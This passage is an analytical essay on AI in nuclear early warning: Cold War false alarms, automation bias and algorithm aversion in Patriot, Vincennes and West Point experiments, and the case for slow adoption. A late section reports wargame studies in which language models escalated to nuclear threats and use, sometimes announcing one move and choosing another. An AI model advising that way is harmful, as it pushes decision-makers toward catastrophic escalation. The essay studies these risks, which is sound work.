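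Copple describes the 2023 surprise as a failure to believe evidence that Israel already had. Collecting intelligence differently would not necessarily have fixed that, so Copple's account doesn't establish what critics often claim, that the surprise came from too much faith in sensors and intercepted messages and too few human sources. The case is poor evidence that technology lulled Israel into the surprise or that more technology would have prevented it.

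*Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) separates three ways a warning can fail: the analysis may be poor, the message may not get through the organisation, or leaders may not accept it. In Copple's account, both Israeli failures were mainly failures of analysis. Germany and France were surprised over Ukraine in 2022 because their leaders did not accept the warnings. Software that reads more reports could improve the analysis and possibly help the message get through, but it is hard to see how it would have persuaded German leaders.

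### The cry-wolf effect and the cost of waiting

False alarms can cause missed attacks, because people who have heard several stop responding. In June 1980, Brown wrote to Carter that repeated false alarms must not "cause a real alarm to be ignored". Israel had a similar experience in 1973. That spring, it put forces on alert for an Egyptian attack that did not come. The analysts who had thought war unlikely were proved right, and they still thought it unlikely in October, shortly before Egypt attacked.

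This cry-wolf effect can result from sound reasoning. Suppose a leader thinks a warning service is equally likely to be good, with half its alarms real, or poor, with one in 20 real. The first alarm then has a 27.5% chance of being real. If it is false, the service looks more likely to be poor, and the chance that the second alarm is real falls to about 21%. After two false alarms, the chance for the third is about 15%. A leader who would mobilise at 20% would therefore respond to the first two and ignore the third. An attacker can exploit this by staging preparations and calling them off, as Egypt did with its exercises.

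Leaders may lose less trust in a warning system if they know why an alarm was false and somebody has fixed the cause. NORAD had a partial explanation in 1980. Brown told Carter that engineers couldn't make the suspected chip fail again in tests, and Podvig points out that a chip that inserts twos doesn't explain displays of 6 and 9,000 missiles. A learning system's errors would be harder to trace, so leaders could lose more trust in it after one false alarm than they did in the old computers.

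Waiting until the evidence is beyond doubt can leave a country too little time to mobilise. If mobilising takes 48 hours and the country waits for unmistakable evidence that arrives only 24 hours before the attack, it will not be ready in time. Copple recalls a meeting at which American officers argued for more than 90 minutes about what "unambiguous warning" meant and disagreed more at the end than at the start. Copple wants military plans to rely instead on ambiguous warning, based on how ready an adversary's forces are to attack.

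That would reduce missed attacks, but forces would also respond to many more false alarms. It is a good policy for responses that take little effort and are easy to reverse. SAC's order to start the bombers' engines was meant to be such a response, and the senators didn't object to it. But an adversary may see even these responses. In 1980, reporters asked whether Soviet duty officers who saw the American alert might raise their own, which American crews would then see. The official who answered would not assure them that this couldn't happen, and hoped that the Soviet Union had safeguards as good as the American ones.

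### Normal accidents or reliable organisations?

Two theories about dangerous technology explain this history differently. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems are bound to have serious accidents, however good their staff. The parts of these systems interact in ways nobody foresees, and they are tightly coupled, meaning one event leads to the next too quickly for people to step in. Extra safeguards may not help, because each adds parts that can fail. High reliability theory, the rival view, came from researchers who studied organisations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They found that people can run hazardous systems with very few accidents if leaders put safety first, backups overlap, staff train constantly and the organisation learns from its mistakes.

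Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and largely sided with Perrow. The book recounts an incident on 28 October 1962, at the end of the Cuban missile crisis, when radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile flying from Cuba towards Florida. They had been running a test tape of such an attack when a satellite came over the horizon. In 1979, NORAD again let a simulated attack into its live system. According to the National Security Archive's summary of Sagan's view, officials blamed cheap chips and individual mistakes rather than their design of the system, which they had persuaded themselves was foolproof.

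High reliability theory explains well how people caught the errors. Separate sensors and data paths worked as designed, and trained officers drew the right conclusion, usually within minutes. The organisation also learned, and GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, lists the repairs: a separate test centre costing $16 million, a new format for the line-check message, and a display that let NORAD see what it was sending out. Brzezinski, in *Missile Warning Incident*, told Carter of a permanent secure telephone link between the command centres. NORAD had launched fighters in November 1979 but launched none in June 1980. Warning failures continued after 1980, but the nuclear specialist Bruce Blair found that they no longer set off alerts.

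Perrow's theory is better at explaining where the errors came from. The line-check message of 1980 and the satellite's viewing angle in 1983 were both precautions, and each produced a false warning of attack. NORAD set off another alarm while searching for the 1980 fault. Engineers fixed each problem after it appeared, but the next one was different. In 1985 GAO reported that the false events had not stopped. New AI software would add the kind of interactions Perrow had in mind, even if it were meant to reduce false alarms.

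How dangerous the alarms were is still disputed. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States was "in no way" close to nuclear war in June 1980. The auditors testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, urged an outside investigation because the Joint Chiefs and SAC "cannot be left to review the problems alone". Sagan objects to the official optimism because these alarms came at fairly quiet moments. Commanders might have reacted more strongly if a Soviet missile test had coincided with one, or if the two countries had been in a crisis.

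The fact that no false alarm has led to nuclear war is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Brzezinski (1978), in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, told Carter that there had been seven false alarms since 1960, and the alarms of November 1979 and of 3 and 6 June 1980 bring the total to ten. If each had carried a 5% risk of nuclear war, which would be very high, the chance of avoiding war through all ten would still have been about 60%. Also, we can study only the false alarms that did not end in war. Archives cannot correct this bias, because a full nuclear exchange might have left no declassified documents and few historians.

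Even the alarms that ended harmlessly are poorly recorded. NORAD's spokesmen told the senators that a computer or communications device sent out false information perhaps two or three times a year, but nobody had kept a record of these errors before June 1980.

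## How do officers and analysts respond to machine advice?

The officers who caught the false alarms of 1979 to 1983 worked with fixed-rule computers, and most could compare what the computer showed with other sensors. Whether a future crew would check a learning system as carefully depends partly on how people treat advice from machines. People can trust a machine too much (automation bias) or reject advice they should have followed (algorithm aversion).

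Automation bias can lead a person to act on a wrong prompt (an error of commission) or to miss something because the machine didn't flag it (an error of omission). *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* also distinguishes people who never look at easily available contrary evidence from people who know about it and follow the machine anyway. A screen showing the raw sensor readings might help the first group but would do little for the second.

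| What the machine reports | If the crew accepts it | If the crew rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| An attack that isn't happening | False alarm (error of commission) | The crew catches the mistake |
| An attack that is happening | Timely warning | Missed warning (algorithm aversion) |
| Nothing, during an attack | Missed warning (error of omission) | The crew finds the attack from other evidence |
| Nothing, and there is no attack | Correct silence | False alarm raised by the crew |

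### Patriot and Vincennes

In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries misclassified two friendly aircraft and shot them down, killing three people. The Patriot air-defence system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and can fire by itself or wait for an operator's approval. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, report that in some of that year's incidents the system fired only after an operator approved.

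The Army had taught Patriot operators to trust the system. Official guidance made automatic firing the default, because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Critics said training consisted of rote drills. The Patriot had also done well in the 1991 Gulf War. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, blamed a series of human and machine failures, including displays and software that didn't suit the mission.

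The US Navy has a similar system, Aegis, but trained its crews to rely more on their own judgement. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing nearly 300 people. The ship's data showed an aircraft climbing in a civilian air corridor at an airliner's speed, but officers in the control room reported a fighter descending to attack. The Los Angeles Times' *Tragedy Without Blame* noted that the correct information was on the ship's screens, and that the crew of at least one other American ship nearby interpreted the same data correctly.

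The mistake also reached Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who at first described the aircraft as diving at more than 500 miles an hour. The Navy's investigation found that it had been climbing at no more than 475, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

The crew of the Vincennes may not have knowingly rejected machine advice, although writers often cite the case as an example of algorithm aversion. Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History* quotes an account in which the captain asked about the contact by its track number, 4474, after the computer had reassigned that number to an American jet that was descending and given the airliner a different one. The source is weak, but if it is right, at least one of the false reports that the airliner was descending correctly described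 the American jet. The crew also had reason to expect a diving fighter, because they were fighting Iranian boats at the time and intelligence had suggested an attack that weekend.

Distrust of a machine doesn't necessarily make people more cautious about using force. A Navy training manual from 1991 told Aegis crews that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft might be faulty. If time was short and an aircraft didn't send the right reply, they were to assume it was an enemy.

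### The West Point experiment

These two cases were chosen because they were disasters, so they can't show how often people make either mistake. Experiments can, at least for simple tasks. There seems to be no public experiment on missile-warning crews, and the closest substitute is a test of future US Army officers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 civilians from an earlier survey in nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education.

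Participants had to decide whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail. The experiment ran as follows:

1. Participants did five practice rounds with no time limit and learned after each whether they were right.
2. They then judged ten aircraft, five easier and five harder, with ten or seven seconds for each and some features partly or fully hidden.
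3. After each answer, an adviser usually offered an opinion. The instructions described it as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.
4. Participants kept their answer or changed it. In about one round in nine they got no advice and couldn't change it.

The researchers based their main results only on the easier rounds with AI advice, because participants couldn't always have worked out the right answer in the harder ones.

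| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Adjusted chance of following wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The adjusted figures are more useful. They come from a regression on 870 rounds in which the AI was wrong, and they allow for differences in age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. The 3.9% and 9.0% are lower because they appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right. The AI was wrong about half the time, so the 20 cadet errors came from roughly 258 rounds with wrong advice (7.8%) and the 143 civilian errors from about 796 (18%). Those rates are close to the adjusted ones.

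The same check casts doubt on the aversion figures. If the AI gave correct advice in about 258 cadet rounds, 229 rejections would mean that cadets rejected correct advice 89% of the time. The rate for civilians would be 90%. The researchers probably counted advice as followed only when a participant changed an answer to match it. Participants who started with the correct answer, got matching advice and kept their answer would then count as having rejected the advice.

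A rough correction is to assume that first answers were right as often as in the practice rounds, which was 77% of the time for cadets and 52% for civilians. Right advice would then have contradicted about 59 cadet answers. Cadets changed 29 of them, so they would have rejected good advice about half the time, compared with about 80% for civilians. The gap in following wrong advice also widens, to about 10% for cadets and 35% for civilians. These estimates are crude because the practice rounds had no time limit, but they cast doubt on the paper's findings that the two groups were equally averse to AI and that aversion was far more common than automation bias.

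### When is following the machine a mistake?

With two possible answers, guessing is right half the time, so civilians who scored 52% in practice were barely doing better than that. A person who is guessing has good reason to take advice. Let h be the chance that the person is right and m the chance that the machine is, and assume that they make their mistakes independently. When the two disagree:

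P(machine is right) = m(1 − h) / [m(1 − h) + h(1 − m)]

If participants believed the AI was right 80% of the time, a typical civilian should have expected it to be right in 79% of disagreements, and a typical cadet in only 54%. Civilians could therefore have followed more bad advice than cadets without being more biased. But the gap between the groups remained after the regression adjusted for practice scores, so skill probably isn't the whole explanation.

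Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training, including its teaching about AI, may explain the difference, though they say they can't prove it. Their regression gives little support to the part about AI, because knowledge of AI didn't predict who followed wrong advice once they controlled for whether someone was a cadet. Something else about the cadets may matter more, such as confidence in their own answers or practice at deciding under pressure. Cadets did pay more attention than civilians to whether an adviser had been tested, and changed their answers almost twice as often when it had been.

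The comparison has other weaknesses. The cadets were all American, while the civilians came from nine countries. The civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, when far more people had used a language model. The researchers reply that recognising an aircraft takes no knowledge of AI. That is true, but experience with AI may still affect whether someone trusts its advice. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part.

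The cadets were also about 22 years old, had never worked in a warning centre, and faced no consequences for a wrong answer. They gave their own answer before hearing the AI's, whereas a warning crew usually sees the alarm first and has no earlier judgement to defend. The experiment couldn't measure errors of omission, the kind that would lead a crew to miss an attack.

Perhaps the biggest difference is that the experiment's AI was no more accurate than chance, while warning software is right almost all the time. A 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made more automation-bias errors with a machine that was consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. In a 1999 experiment described in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, people who monitored a system with a very reliable aid did worse than people with no aid. They missed events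 that the aid failed to flag, and they followed it even when other indicators, which were always right, contradicted it. Software that gave one false alarm in 27 years would give a crew almost no practice at doubting it. The figure for warning officers could therefore be higher than 8.3%, though their training and the stakes might lower it.

### Does knowing about AI help?

The civilians came from a larger survey of 9,000 adults, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn 2023; journal version 2024). Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and people who knew a lot to trust it about the right amount. Their scale combined knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. The estimated chance that someone would change an answer after AI advice was 20% at the bottom of the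 scale, peaked at 25%, and fell to 16% at the top.

The rise is better supported than the fall. The highest score was 0.86 out of 1, and at that score the published coefficients give a chance of about 19%, close to where the curve began. The 16% seems to apply to a perfect score. The same coefficients put the peak at a score of about 0.42. The cadets averaged 0.41 on a slightly different version of the scale, so the West Point paper's claim that they had got past the overconfident stage is uncertain.

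The advice was right about half the time, so changing an answer was not necessarily an error. Results from people who had done badly in practice are better evidence that knowledge of AI helps. In this group, about half of the changes that mattered were improvements among those who knew least about AI, compared with nearly 70% among those who knew most. If this carried over to warning, a short course on AI might be worse than none for some officers, and a thorough one would be worth the time. It may not, because recognising an aircraft from its outline takes seconds, while judging whether an army is about to attack takes much longer and draws on many kinds of evidence.

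The survey also found that people deferred more to a human adviser than to an AI when the instructions called the adviser extensively tested, but more to the AI when the instructions said the adviser was still in testing. An agency that gives analysts an unfinished tool therefore can't assume that calling it a pilot will make them careful.

### What serving officers say and do

Serving officers have taken part in other experiments, though none about warning. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Many were between 36 and 55 years old, and the services draw their generals and admirals from this group. Each officer read descriptions of an imaginary AI technology in a large war and rated their trust in it. Lushenko varied nine features at random across the descriptions to estimate the effect of each. This table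 gives average trust on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Feature | Less trusted | More trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Moderate: 0.59 | Maximum: 0.70 |
| Control | Fully autonomous: 0.59 | Shared with people: 0.68 |
| Civilian deaths | Highest level: 0.47 | Not given |
| Contribution to the mission | Not given | High: 0.67 |

Officers also trusted AI more for collecting intelligence (0.68) than for strikes, and more when international rules governed it. Whether China or Russia had adopted the same technology made no clear difference to their trust. So the fear of falling behind, which drives orders from Washington, didn't lead the officers who would carry out those orders to trust AI more.

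Most of these preferences are sensible, but one officer's comment is close to algorithm aversion: "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." Officers' ratings of an imaginary weapon are weak evidence of what they would do with a real alert. Lushenko presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions, but the scenario described Army forces using a technology in battle. The earlier article *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) argues that officers may approve technologies they don't trust. If so, low trust wouldn't necessarily slow adoption, and wide use wouldn't prove that officers believed the output.

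*Black Box Warfare* (2026) came closer to real working conditions, with two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a decision-support system for targeting. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, especially if many civilians might die. The difference disappeared when the information was more detailed. The researchers found no automation bias.

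The participants' hesitation is good evidence against the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a computer proposes. The study doesn't establish that they were wrong to hesitate, because preferring a human source is a mistake only if the machine is at least as reliable. Participants may also have been more careful because they knew they were being studied. A reader commenting on Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), a blog post about the study, pointed out that the paper itself mentions reports of Israeli operators in Gaza approving targets in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong, and that Israel's use of the system reflected the level of confidence commanders had decided to accept.

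If this account is right, the important choice came from a rule rather than from any operator's psychology. Rules also determined the Patriot's automatic default and the response of the American bomber crews who started their engines in 1980 because procedure required it. An agency whose checklist requires officers to act on every alert could still get automation bias, even if those officers knew exactly how far to trust the machine.

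Another possibility is that people mostly ignore the advice. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* reports experiments that cast doubt on whether personnel will pay attention to such tools at all.

### Horowitz's three stages

Most of these experiments measured people at one moment, but trust changes as a technology improves and its users get used to it. Horowitz divides this process into three stages, according to whether people overestimate how well the technology works, underestimate it, or judge it roughly right.

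| Stage | Beliefs about the technology | What the model predicts for warning |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | Better than the reality | Militaries give software warning tasks too early and may cut the number of watch officers; crews accept false alarms |
| Trust gap | Worse than the reality | Militaries turn down software that could have exposed a false alarm or given leaders more time |
| Calibration | Close to the reality | Crews rely on software where it works and check it where it doesn't |

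Horowitz considers the first stage the most dangerous for nuclear stability. The American Civil War provides an example of the second. Leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles although breech-loading and repeating rifles already worked well, and their army probably fought worse as a result. More recently, soldiers who needed air support said they preferred an aircraft with a pilot on board to a drone with identical capabilities.

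Technologies don't always pass through the stages in order. An accident caused by overconfidence can turn an organisation against a whole technology, which Horowitz calls backsliding. He also suggests that a small trust gap might be more useful than perfect calibration in detecting missile attacks, because crews who trusted a good system slightly less than it deserved would be less likely to accept one of its rare false alarms. That distrust could also lead them to dismiss a real attack.

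Nobody has published evidence that learning systems work better than missile warning officers believe, so we can't conclude that missile warning is already in a trust gap. From outside, its use of fixed-rule software would look the same whether crews trusted learning systems too little or rightly avoided unreliable ones.

Horowitz calls the model "notional" and accepts that there is little evidence on AI in nuclear systems. A proper test would have to measure, over several years, how well the software performed and how well its users thought it performed. An agency could already do this for tools that translate or count launchers, by asking analysts to estimate a tool's error rate and comparing their estimates with the actual rate. Nobody can measure the chance that a missile-warning system would miss a nuclear attack, so neither a crew nor its testers could check whether the crew's trust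 in it was about right.

The survey results aren't evidence for the three-stage model, though both could be right. In the nine-country study, individuals began with distrust, became overconfident as they learned a little, and then levelled off. The three-stage model describes a whole community, which begins with overconfidence and then passes through distrust.

Software updates are another difficulty. The Union's generals had years to get used to a new rifle, and the rifle stayed the same during that time. The US Department of Defense now wants new commercial models within 30 days of their release. Analysts who had spent six months learning when to doubt one model might trust its replacement too much on some tasks and too little on others.

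## Does slow adoption reduce the risk of automated escalation?

Slow adoption of AI for warning lowers the risk of automated escalation if armed forces use the time to find faults and train the people who will check the output. Waiting alone reduces the risk much less. It keeps flawed software out of service for a few years, but it also keeps out software that might have prevented a false alarm, and it doesn't affect the AI that staffs already use outside the warning system.

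### The case for caution

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz starts from the premise that "militaries want their systems to work". A warning system with serious safety flaws doesn't work, so a military has its own reasons to test one thoroughly and reject it if it fails. Horowitz accepts that fully automated early warning would make accidents more likely, but asks why any military would want it. Many predictions of AI-driven nuclear war assume that armed forces will install software they can't validate, which would be unusual behaviour for them.

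Militaries do want their warning systems to work, but that didn't prevent the false alarms of the Cold War. In 1979, for example, a simulated attack reached the live display of American warning computers. People who want a reliable system look for the faults they can imagine, but other faults only turn up after months or years of use. That is a reason to run new software for a long time before anyone relies on it, while crews keep using an older system whose faults they know.

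Horowitz also suggests that the danger is greatest when AI develops at a moderate pace. If it improves very quickly, it may be reliable before anyone installs it, and if it improves slowly, militaries will see that it isn't ready. The worst case is software that is good enough to attract buyers but still has serious safety problems. If so, caution is most valuable for a limited period, and continuing to refuse the software in ten years might be a mistake even if refusing it makes sense today.

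In *The Case for Caution* (2025), the former defence official Morgan Plummer defends "slow and steady" adoption with examples from history. Plummer recounts how the US Army reorganised itself in the 1950s into small battle groups designed for a nuclear battlefield. The groups were too small for prolonged fighting, and the experiment left the Army less ready for nearly a decade. In the early 2000s the Army began redesigning its forces around unmanned vehicles and automation under the Future Combat Systems programme. The technology didn't mature, and the Army lost tens of billions of dollars. Plummer thinks current AI is still brittle, and describes a test in which marines hid inside a cardboard box and approached an autonomous weapon without its sensors detecting them.

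Plummer concedes that the Pentagon's slowness may be mostly inertia but thinks it protects the department from its own enthusiasm. The historical cases differ somewhat from warning, because reorganising an army is much harder to undo than adding a program to a command centre. Plummer also wants the department to use AI now for intelligence analysis, which includes strategic warning. The argument therefore supports caution about missile warning and weapons more than caution about tools that help analysts read.

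### A worked example

AI could reduce the number of false alarms while making people less careful about checking the ones that remain. Suppose a country's warning system produces ten serious false alarms a decade, and people fail to catch one in 100. On average, one gets through each century. If AI removed eight of the ten, more would get through than before if people missed over one in 20 of those that remained.

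| Warning system | False alarms per decade | People fail to catch | Get through per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10 | 1 in 100 | 0.1 |
| With AI, poor checking | 2 | 1 in 10 | 0.2 |
| With AI, break-even | 2 | 1 in 20 | 0.1 |
| With AI, good checking | 2 | 1 in 50 | 0.04 |

In general, if people currently miss a share m of false alarms and AI removes a share f of all false alarms, AI makes the country safer as long as people miss less than m / (1 − f) of the rest. Here m is 0.01 and f is 0.8, so the limit is 0.01 / 0.2, or one in 20. The country would still be safer if people missed almost five times the share of false alarms they miss now.

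Crews might exceed that one-in-20 margin. The West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8% of the time, although recognising aircraft in a classroom is a poor guide to work in a warning centre. Crews would also have less practice, because they would see a serious false alarm once every five years instead of every year. The two remaining alarms would be the ones that looked enough like an attack to get past the software, so people would probably find them harder to reject too.

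The software might also introduce errors of its own. If it removed eight false alarms but added three new ones, there would be five in total, and the break-even point would drop from one in 20 to one in 50.

The figure of one in 100 is invented, and there are too few known cases to produce a better one. People caught all ten of the known American false alarms from 1960 to June 1980, but at the usual 95% confidence level, that record is consistent with a failure rate as high as one in four. A false alarm that people fail to catch also might not start a war, since the president may still decide to wait.

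The example's most important omission is missed attacks. Software that removes false alarms discards some detections, and it might discard a real one. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a real attack in a decade, and that the filter raises the chance of missing it by one percentage point. The expected number of missed attacks would then go up by only 0.0001 a decade, while good checking would cut the false alarms that get through by 0.06. The filter seems well worth using on those numbers, but an enemy who learned what it discards could design an attack to match, and the chance of missing that attack might be close to 100%. The damage would be worst for a country without a secure second-strike capability.

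### Would better detection give leaders more time?

If warning software that works well is available, adopting it slowly delays its benefits. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, argues like Horowitz that AI in early warning could give leaders more time to decide, and thinks this could help them calm a crisis. Agahi describes how software could also make warnings more trustworthy by comparing the heat signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles.

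However, software can save only the time people now spend on processing and assessment, which is about three minutes in Blair's timeline. The president would benefit only if the calls and briefings that follow also started earlier. The extra time would also come at the start, before ground radars could confirm the attack. A policy of not launching before impact would give the president far more time than any software could.

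Messmer also warns that a system trained on data from other crises could misread signals in a nuclear one. Software that saves minutes in every peacetime test could still lose them in a crisis by raising a false alarm. This is a good reason to test it for longer, but not to rule it out forever. The argument for moving quickly is strongest for tools that help people question an alarm, such as one that recognises a faulty sensor. Even these can do harm if they mistake signs of a real attack for a sensor fault.

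### Escalation that starts outside the warning system

Slow adoption of AI in missile warning doesn't slow down the rest of a war. The guest commentary in AI Frontiers argues that no leader will let AI start a nuclear war, but that AI is making it more likely that people will. One reason is that governments feel less secure when they compete for a technology whose strength they can't easily measure. Another is deception, and the commentary notes that American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images online.

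The third concern in the commentary is speed. Hypersonic gliders use AI-enabled guidance to manoeuvre around sensors, so defenders detect them later and could have under ten minutes to verify an attack and respond, down from 15–30. People decide badly under such time pressure and tend to settle on the first ideas proposed. During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials suggested many of the most dangerous options in the first few days but had time to drop them.

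Horowitz describes how conventional war could have a similar effect. If AI speeds up the fighting, a government may fear that it will lose, or that its leaders will be killed, before it can make a considered decision about nuclear weapons. It might respond by adopting launch on warning, or by authorizing commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. Either step would make a false alarm more dangerous, even if the warning system contained no AI. Horowitz responds that nuclear war plans already allow for rapid conventional defeat, but acknowledges that this is less reassuring where conventional and nuclear forces share command systems, because an attack on one may look like an attack on the other.

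The line between conventional defence and nuclear warning is also becoming harder to draw. In a notice titled *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies for AI that combines satellite images, radar, live video and classified reports into one picture of space and missile threats. The results must appear within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two. The alerts must work in processes that involve an analyst, processes that a person supervises and can interrupt, and automated processes.

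Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) links this demand to missile defence, where operators have only moments to decide how to use scarce interceptors. Proposals were due on 24 September 2026, so the notice shows what the department wants but not what it has installed. The department asks for sensible safeguards, including confidence scores, visible reasoning and a record of where the data came from. But if the system works as described, an AI-generated missile alert could reach commanders through a conventional defence network while nuclear warning crews are still assessing the same launch.

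So caution about the launch decision covers only part of the problem. It could be extended to these other systems, although their users have much stronger reasons to want speed. Kreps (2025) notes in *AI on the Frontline* that NATO members are installing AI systems with different confidence thresholds and operating rules, so allies may interpret the same data differently, and one might fire while another was still checking. Kreps proposes common rules under which a high-confidence identification could authorise immediate action, a medium one would go to a person for review, and a low one would prompt more collection. Such rules may be reasonable for identifying a tank, but they would be dangerous for warning of a surprise attack, because attacks are so rare that even a very confident alert may well be false.

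### Language models in simulated crises

Language models could influence a crisis by the same indirect route, through the summaries and lists of options that staff prepare for leaders. The best-known test of how they behave is by Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*. Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. They played 21 games with 329 turns in all. A turn worked like this:

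1. Each model assessed the situation, its opponent and its own abilities.
2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
3. It announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could be different. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.
4. The program revealed both actions at once and usually moved territory towards the side that had escalated further. A big enough lead won the game.
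5. Each nuclear-level action had a 5–15% chance of an accident that made it more extreme. Only the side that had the accident knew it was one.

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives the same figure in its headline for signalling, which is much milder and includes putting nuclear forces on display. Both figures appear in the paper, and each corresponds to 20 of the 21 games. But Payne counts every action ranked at or above a tactical strike as nuclear "use", and the scale ranks a threat to destroy cities above a tactical strike. Some of the 20 games may therefore have included a threat but no nuclear explosion.

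All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action and the accident rule turned it into all-out war. Threats rarely worked, as opponents reduced their own level of escalation after only 25% of nuclear-level actions. No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when it was losing.

The rules explain at least part of this. A side generally gained territory by escalating further than its opponent and usually lost ground by conceding. In one scenario, the models were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and that success required "decisive nuclear action". There were only 21 games and no human players for comparison. The 95% is therefore not an estimate of how often an AI adviser would recommend nuclear weapons. It is even further from an estimate of how often a government would use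 them, because real leaders also have advisers, allies and a strong wish to stay alive.

The effect of deadlines is more relevant to warning. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2's median peak escalation was 175 on Payne's scale, which means moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. In games with a deadline, it was 900, which is above a threat to destroy cities. The scenarios with deadlines also had different stakes, so the deadline may not be the only cause. But missile warning always comes with a deadline, and an agency that tested a model only without one might underestimate how far it would escalate.

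Two later studies produced very different results. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 expert-written scenarios and collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, but recommended nuclear threats in 8–22% of answers. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear power facing a non-nuclear opponent that could not retaliate. All three studies tested GPT-5.2.

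| Study | What the model faced | What GPT-5.2 did |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | A long contest in which escalation gained territory | Reached the level of tactical use or above in 64% of its games, and in all those with a deadline |
| Touchent | One final move, with orders to win and no possible retaliation | Launched nuclear weapons in 93–100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | One recommendation, with no score to win | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers |

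The same model's willingness to escalate can vary widely between games, and smaller changes also affect it. In one of Touchent's scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs when the prompt was in English and 17% when it was in Japanese, under the same rules. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24% of those prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff officer who asked once would see a single confident answer and not know that the next might be different.

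Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and people might disagree just as much. None of these studies tested an institution, where several people would read the output and argue about it. They do show that a good result in one test is weak evidence of how a model will behave with other prompts or under time pressure, so an agency needs to test the system it plans to use.

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, draw a less cautious conclusion. They reran an earlier war game using Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Copies of the model played eight countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 kinds of action. A program scored the actions from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear attack. They ran each version of the game ten times.

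Two simple changes greatly reduced escalation. The first was to lower the "temperature", a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 cut the average escalation score from 6.37 to 3.96, and lowering it almost to zero cut the score to 3.33. The second was to tell the model to write down ways to de-escalate before it acted, which cut the score by 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76. Nuclear actions, which had averaged 0.08 per country per game, or about six across all ten games, fell to zero. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

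The results are encouraging, but six nuclear actions is a small number, and escalation still rose over the 14 days in every version. Elbaum and Panter also didn't measure whether the countries achieved their goals. A model told to look for ways to de-escalate will probably find some, even when the other side is about to attack, and the game couldn't show whether that made the model worse at warning. The study is still a good example of what testing can achieve, because it took an experiment to find a fix that was free and needed fewer than 50 words.

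### Can delay end in a rush?

An organisation that puts off AI in peacetime may adopt it hurriedly in war, with less testing. Kreps describes wartime adoption outpacing training and written procedures. Ukraine's developers update its Delta battle-management system in days while units are using it to fight. India deployed its Akashteer air-defence system in 2024 before it had finished writing the procedures. If no approved tool exists, people find their own. Ukrainian soldiers coordinated through WhatsApp and Telegram because these were convenient. In September 2024, the government banned Telegram from official devices, fearing Russia could use it to track movements.

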